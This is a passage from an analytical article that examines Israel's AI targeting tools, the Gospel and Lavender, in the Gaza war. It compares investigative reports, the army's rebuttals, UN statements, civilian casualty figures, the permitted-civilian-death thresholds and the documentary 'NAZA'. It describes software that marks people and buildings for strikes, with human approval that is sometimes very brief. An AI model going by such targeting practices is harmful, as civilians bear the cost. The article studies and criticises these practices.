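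Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, also lists power targets among the things that the Gospel identifies, although +972 Magazine's sources on power targets had not connected them with the software. This mistake does not affect the organisation's legal point that the psychological effect of destroying a building does not make it a lawful target. On the Gospel's legality in general, Human Rights Watch concludes that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on the Gospel's recommendations without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result.

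Sylvia started from nearly the opposite view of the data. In his first RUSI commentary, he doubted that the Gospel was as capable as reported and argued that constant surveillance gave the army near-comprehensive knowledge of the places it struck. From this and the army's plentiful precision munitions, he inferred that most civilian deaths from air strikes were "intentional and accounted for".

After the Lavender investigation, Sylvia partly changed his mind. In his second commentary for RUSI, written about nine months into the war, he argued that the number of strikes supported the claim that people were not thoroughly analysing each target. He then went through the whole targeting process and found many steps, most of them outside the software, that can raise or lower the number of civilian deaths. Someone decides how certain an identification must be. A planner chooses the bomb, and a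 guided 2,000-pound bomb can hit the right house and still kill people hundreds of metres away. After a strike, analysts can compare the deaths with the estimate and correct the model. Sylvia saw no sign that the army was doing this, and if it wasn't, the software would keep repeating its errors.

He and Human Rights Watch therefore point to different legal failures. Poor data would mean that the army hit the wrong people or underestimated how many people were inside, which mainly raises questions about distinction and precautions. If the data were good, commanders knew roughly how many civilians would die, and the question is whether those deaths were excessive. The old census figures are firmer evidence than Sylvia's inference from the density of surveillance, since drones cannot count people indoors. But five of +972 Magazine's sources said that target files contained the expected number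 of deaths, so not every strike can be explained by the army not knowing how many people it would kill.

### Software, rules or both

The casualty figures allow a rough test of why deaths increased. Deaths per day equal targets struck per day multiplied by deaths per target. Producing targets faster can raise the number struck, while looser limits, larger bombs and fewer warnings raise deaths per target. The comparison below uses the UN's death tolls and the strike totals given earlier.

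| | 2014 war | 2023 war, to about 10 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day | 44 | 317 | about 7 times |
| Targets struck per day | 103 to 122 | 429 | 3.5 to 4.2 times |
| Deaths per target | 0.36 to 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.7 to 2.1 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also roughly doubled. These figures are crude because they include militants and people killed by ground fire, and the army may not have counted targets in the same way in both wars. The Gospel also doesn't account for all the growth in strikes, since thousands of targets came from the pre-war target bank or from troops, and commanders chose the pace of the strikes.

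Sylvia concludes that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". The record partly supports him, because Israel was bombing family homes in 2014, before the targeting division existed. People, not an algorithm, also decided to raise the collateral damage threshold and end roof knocking.

Still, the software may have changed the available choices. The Jerusalem Post reported that faster processing altered "the very category of targets" that intelligence could pursue. Elliott suggested that if many reports about one militant mention the same address, software that links people to places will pick out that address, which will very often be his family's home. This is conjecture about the Gospel's design, but it would explain how a tool meant to find military sites could turn up so many homes.

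Klonowska adds that engineers also make policy when they decide whose data to label as a Hamas operative's and what accuracy is good enough. A commander who later accepts the software's suggestion also accepts those decisions, perhaps without knowing about them. This is a good objection to treating software and rules as separate causes.

Critics and defenders of the system have both drawn too much from the destruction. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked Brumfiel how to explain the devastation of Gaza if the system worked as the army claimed. The system could work perfectly and still produce that result, because correctly identifying a militant's home does not protect the other people in it. The same point weakens Blaise Misztal's defence of the system in JINSA's *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says*. JINSA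 is the Washington think tank that the army briefed in 2021. Misztal stressed that an analyst and then a military lawyer review each target, but their review protects civilians only as much as the rules they apply do.

The evidence best fits the explanation, also given by an expert to The Washington Post, that looser limits on civilian deaths and faster targeting together led to a higher toll. The rules set how many civilian deaths were acceptable in a single strike, and faster targeting gave commanders more occasions to apply those rules. How much the Gospel itself increased the toll remains unknown.

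### Reactions at the United Nations

The UN's statements on Israeli AI targeting in April 2024 responded to the Lavender investigation, not the November 2023 report. At a briefing to mark six months of war, Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "deeply troubled" by the reports and that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions affecting whole families to "the cold calculation of algorithms". Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, focused on the reported allowance of 15 or 20 deaths for each junior Hamas member, according to The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza* (2024). That allowance applies to the people who approve strikes, and it would raise the same legal problem if they had found the target without AI.

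A group of independent UN experts, including Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, named the Gospel in a statement on the United Nations website. UN News' *News in Brief 15 April 2024* reported that they believed the alleged use of AI had taken an "unprecedented toll" on civilians, housing and services. According to Kataeb's *UN Experts Decry Israel’s Reported Use of AI in Gaza ‘Domicide’*, they were responding to the investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The experts had not confirmed the reporting, and their statement begins its passage on the Gospel and Lavender with "If proven true".

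They also argued from the timing of the deaths, in remarks quoted by The Express Tribune. They said that more than 15,000 deaths, almost half of all civilian deaths up to then, had occurred in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to have relied largely on AI to select targets. But Gaza's own count was 14,800 on 23 November, nearly seven weeks in, and it did not separate civilians from militants. Those weeks also saw the heaviest bombing and the loosest reported limits, so their death toll does not isolate the effect of AI.

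### Why a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the Gospel

Governments have for years discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Mimran and his co-authors place the Gospel outside those talks because it is not a weapon and does not make the decision to attack. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, agrees that none of the four Israeli tools is an autonomous weapon. Brianna Rosen, who studies military AI, complained to Responsible Statecraft that the debate had focused on "killer robots" while armies were already putting AI to other uses. Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* called for an international response that would cover AI targeting.

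In 2023 the governments in those talks asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even a strict ban might not cover the Gospel if it kept the usual definition of autonomous weapons.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of new weapons and new "means" of warfare. Mimran and his co-authors think "means" includes the Gospel, but Israel has not joined the protocol, and they doubt that the duty binds states outside it. Israel was also not among the 47 states that had endorsed a US-led political declaration on responsible military AI by November 2023, according to Defense Mirror.

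The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every strike, including those planned with software. They are hard to enforce from outside when only the army knows what the software recommended and what the analyst checked. Under the usual definition, the Gospel is not an autonomous weapon because a human approves its recommendations, however long the review takes. Klonowska also warns that the line between recommendation tools and autonomous weapons is easy to cross in practice, because engineers can connect a recommendation tool to other software or adapt it for another purpose.

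## Later investigations and the army's rebuttals, 2024 to 2026

### Lavender and the choice of homes

On 3 April 2024, Abraham's *Lavender* revised the 2023 report's account, which could lead readers to conclude that the Gospel picked out the family homes that the air force bombed. His sources were six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and had worked directly with AI that marked people for assassination, while several of the 2023 sources had spoken about earlier wars.

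According to the six, the Gospel marked buildings that the army said militants operated from, and Lavender marked people. Lavender learned the traits of known militants from data on them, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a cut-off, and everyone above it became a potential target. Other software linked each person to a family house, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when that person came home. An officer then marked the house for bombing.

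Finding a house this way does not require the Gospel, but the 2023 sources had said that the Gospel recommended attacks on militants' homes. Either they used its name loosely for several programs, or more than one system identified homes as targets.

At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to check that it belonged to a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. But a strike still needed a collateral damage check after B.'s review, and his 20-second figure doesn't cover the time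 analysts spent on buildings marked by the Gospel.

If an error rate of 10 percent held for the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The actual rate may well have been higher. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the cut-off, and the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had also included civil defence workers.

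Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which then fell to five and rose again. For a battalion or brigade commander, the army several times approved more than 100 civilian deaths. The 2023 report had described one such approval without a name, date or place, and *Lavender* described two cases in enough detail for others to investigate. One source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023. B. said planners expected more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on 2 December aimed at Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander.

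The officers' accounts conflict in places. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet the army gave blanket approval for Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another source said the army added tens of thousands of names to the tracking programs weeks later. If E. is right, few people died because of the blanket approval, so the 37,000 figure can't be used as a count of strikes.

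One source's remark supports the 2023 claims about power targets. He called junior militants "garbage targets" but considered them more ethical targets than evacuated high-rises that the army brought down "just to cause destruction". He had served in the current war but may have been recalling towers destroyed in an earlier one.

The IDF responded that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. But Abraham had slides from the 2023 Unit 8200 presentation, which show a machine rating people by how closely they resembled known militants. The slides are consistent with his sources' description of Lavender, though the presenter did not use that name in the passages Abraham quotes.

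### The order of 7 October

The New York Times published its own investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), on 26 December 2024. It reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, the military leadership issued an order letting mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking militants and risk the lives of up to 20 civilians each time. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk the lives of five civilians, and rarely ten or more.

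The army had four risk levels, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. The second level matches the "Collateral Damage 5" directive in the 2023 report. The limits then changed several times:

- On 8 October 2023, the high command allowed all strikes together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day.
- Two days later, it removed the daily limit.
- From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.
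- By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that deadly, except those on the most senior commanders.

The army had therefore begun to tighten its rules more than three weeks before +972 Magazine published the 2023 report, but they were still much looser than before the war. This sequence does not include the drop to five that B. remembered. His unit may have had its own limit for a time, or he may have misremembered.

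These findings draw on much broader evidence than Abraham's. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. It also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers familiar with them. Most interviewees were anonymous, so some may also have spoken to Abraham. But the records do not depend on his sources, and the army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, further supports the figure of 20. The Washington Post reported that the group put the accepted toll at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member.

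Kingsley supports several targeting claims that had relied on one or two sources in 2023. Eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of the pre-war target bank within days, and five officers said superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number of targets a day. The order of 7 October also made roof knocking optional, and officers then rarely used it.

The newspaper gives the Gospel a less distinct role than Abraham's second article does, describing it as one of several systems that intelligence units used to locate militants. Units commonly compared a phone's position with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the software recorded the owner's calls and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only if they heard him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing, but three officers said that other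 units treated an entry in Lavender as enough. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of several databases of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the army's description than to Abraham's.

The investigation also complicates the 2023 claim that the army knew roughly how many civilians each strike on a home would kill. Human Rights Watch had been unable to confirm how planners used the map of 620 blocks. Seventeen soldiers and officials have since explained that officers took the estimated share of a block's residents who had left and applied it to each building. If three-quarters of the residents had left, officers would count four people in a house that had 16 residents before the war.

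The Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City had 16 residents before the war. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were sheltering there on 16 November 2023, when a strike aimed at a tunnel hit it. At least 42 died. Although a civilian casualty estimate in a target file is good evidence that the army expected civilian deaths, it is therefore weak evidence that the army knew how many there would be. From November onwards, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command warned their Israeli counterparts about the army's method of estimating civilian numbers.

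In its detailed reply of 26 January, the army said the newspaper had misunderstood the thresholds, which determine how senior the approving officer must be, and that every commander must still judge whether the expected harm in a particular strike is excessive (IDF, 2025). The legal distinction is real, but in practice an officer who needs no higher approval below 20 is free to go up to 20, so it matters whether he really weighed each strike. One of Abraham's sources said that for junior militants the principle of proportionality "did not exist" in practice, while the newspaper found that some commanders tried hard to keep to the old standards.

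The army also said it had never approved an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". It added that it had struck senior figures who were with lower-ranking militants at important military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. The disputed strikes could fall under that exception. Three officers told the newspaper that one of the strikes approved despite an expected danger to more than 100 people was aimed at Ibrahim Biari, a commander killed in late October 2023. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, estimated that the strike killed at least 125 other people.

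The army made concessions on two other points. It accepted that officers had lacked the time or resources for some checks in "certain phases" of the war, and it said that relying on Lavender alone would have broken its rules, though it knew of no such case. It also said that its estimates of civilian harm had been highly accurate. That claim is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the 11 officers who told the newspaper that the army rarely tried to count the civilian dead after a strike.

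### The database of dead fighters

In August 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported figures from a classified military intelligence database, whose existence the army confirmed. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database lists 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all.

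Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. Subtracting 8,900 leaves 44,100, or 83 percent. A weakness of this method is that it treats everyone who is not on the list of dead militants as a civilian. The outlets' sources said the database leaves out militants whose bodies nobody could identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The table gives the result for other totals.

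| Militants among 53,000 dead | Where the number comes from | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Certain deaths in the database | 86% |
| 8,900 | Certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,667 | Needed for two civilians per militant | 67% |
| 20,000 | Claim by the outgoing chief of staff, January 2025 | 62% |
| 26,500 | Needed for one civilian per militant | 50% |

The ratio of two civilians killed for each fighter, which an army spokesman claimed in December 2023, would be correct only if the database were missing about 8,800 dead fighters, almost as many as it contains. The published figures don't rule out a gap that large. An official security source said the army's earlier, higher totals of dead fighters were estimates based largely on reports from officers in the field. Counting the deaths missing from the Health Ministry's total could raise the civilian share, unless many of those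 people were fighters in tunnels.

In late July the army did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" its reply and called the figures incorrect, but did not provide others.

Other counts also disagree. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from Acled, which tracks conflicts, for the months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. Stone and Rose argue in the Journal of Contemporary Antisemitism that the civilian toll was far below what the media claimed and that the ratio of civilians to combatants fell as the war went on.

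A similar subtraction had put civilians at 80 to 93 percent of deaths in the war's first weeks. The database gives that range firmer support, but it covers the whole war, including ground fighting. It does not separate air strikes from other causes of death or identify which strikes began with the Gospel. It also does not prove a focus on junior militants, because senior Hamas figures made up about 1.6 percent of everyone listed and 1 to 3 percent of the listed dead.

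The article gives some evidence of the pressure for numbers. Three sources told +972 Magazine that Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, sent his staff a daily "war dashboard" with the number of militants killed. The article is less reliable on the outlet's own earlier reporting. It says that +972 Magazine revealed the limit of 20 deaths per junior militant in November 2023, but that number first appeared in the later Lavender story.

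### "NAZA" and the approval for 500

Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary "NAZA" premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. The two interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on rooftops in Tel Aviv at night, and disguised their faces and voices. The National's *Naza review* (2026) quotes one soldier as saying "Twenty Naza became a benchmark". Another put the numbers at 20 for a junior militant and 200 for a senior commander.

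The most disputed scene concerns a single strike. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that a witness describes an on-screen map of a neighbourhood, where staff could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. He then says that "there was approval for 500".

| | *Lavender* | Kingsley | Witnesses in "NAZA" | The army |
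|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior militant | 15 or 20, for a time five | 20, from November 2023 ten | 20 | No number gives automatic approval |
| Senior commander | Over 100 | Over 100 in a few cases | 200 | Never over 100 to kill one commander alone |
| Highest for one strike | About 300 | Over 100 | 500 | Nothing close to 500 |

The agreement in the first row is weaker than it looks, because the film and the articles share sources. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they had published some of the testimonies almost immediately, in reports for +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. They do not say which ones, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 24 were among the six officers of 2024, or perhaps the seven sources of 2023. Apart from Abraham's work, the main support for the limit of 20 comes from The New York Times.

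The day after the premiere, the IDF said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served, and that only people select and approve strikes. Three days later it called the claim about 500 civilian deaths "completely false" and said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in which it expected anywhere near that many.

An unnamed military official went into more detail in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). He divided targeting into seven stages, from the analyst's study of the intelligence, through planning, legal review and the commander's decision, to an assessment after the strike. He said that all the witnesses had worked only in the first stage, and that an analyst might see a high estimate and never learn that planners later reduced it by changing the weapon or waiting for people to leave.

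This is a reasonable objection to the claim about 500, which rests on one man's account. A strike's death toll could not confirm or disprove the claim, because the estimate made beforehand can be far too high. A paramedic counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day after the attack on Nofal, for which the army had reportedly accepted 300. The New York Times had also reported a limit of 500, but for all strikes in one day, and the witness may have confused the two. The film's accounts of strikes are little help in checking the claim. The army complained in i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) that they include no targets, dates or places.

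The objection weakens the witnesses' claims about AI much less, because the official said they worked in the first stage, which is where analysts use the Gospel and Lavender. It is also hard to reconcile with the army's first statement, because if the army cannot establish whether these people served, it cannot know which stage they worked in. The official did not have a copy of the film, and the later rebuttal was also written without one. Both relied on press coverage, the directors' statements and a representative who had attended a screening.

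The army issued its full rebuttal on 1 October, and Ben Kimon (2026) lists its seven points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The army denied that its directives had ever given "automatic authorization" to put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 or 200. Two weeks earlier, in *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, The Jerusalem Post had repeated its earlier reporting that the army sometimes sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but never as an automatic approval. The army and the newspaper both deny that the numbers alone decided anything, but neither denies that such numbers existed.

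The army likewise said that AI had "never independently selected targets". In its October 2026 revision, the IDF paper on data technologies also uses the word "independently" about the Gospel and Lavender. It says that staff regularly update Lavender and verify its data, whereas six officers had told The New York Times that such databases sometimes held outdated information.

The directors go further than any of the 2023 sources did, concluding that the killing of civilians was intentional and "the point" of the strikes. They cite an officer who cleared hundreds of strikes on homes where he could hear families going about their lives, and who said he had understood that "the objective is to destroy". His words are strong evidence of what he knew about the people inside, but he was describing his own understanding of the aim, not quoting an order. The army says it never intended to destroy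 the population.

### The argument that AI supplied the means

On 30 November 2026, exactly three years after the first report, +972 Magazine published Ben Daniel's essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. Daniel (2026) argues that Israel's leaders intended to wipe out Gaza from the start and that AI gave them the means. The essay mostly leaves aside the software's accuracy.

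He begins with an exchange that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth had reported. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, briefed the cabinet on the bombing, which had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi said the army had not approved that many, and Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November the army had struck 15,000 targets.

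Ben Daniel concludes that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The strike totals do not prove this, because thousands of the 15,000 targets came from the pre-war bank or from troops on the ground. The anecdote also shows that the prime minister was ready to bomb without approved targets, which the army could have done without AI. But Halevi's answer suggests that the army wanted a file for each strike, and software could produce those files faster. Ben Daniel's argument is strongest for junior militants, because B. had said that Israel did not routinely track them before the war, and officers could hardly have found tens of thousands of them by hand in a few weeks.

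The essay's other argument is about human approval, which the army has stressed as a safeguard since 2023. Ben Daniel writes that when staff can produce targets by the thousand and approve them in seconds, a human signature reveals "remarkably little" about who is being killed, or why. The claim about approval in seconds comes from testimony about Lavender, and lawyers and commanders have sometimes rejected targets. But part of his argument would hold even if every reviewer were careful, because the laws of war apply to each attack separately. An officer can find each strike acceptable without anyone having to judge all the strikes together.
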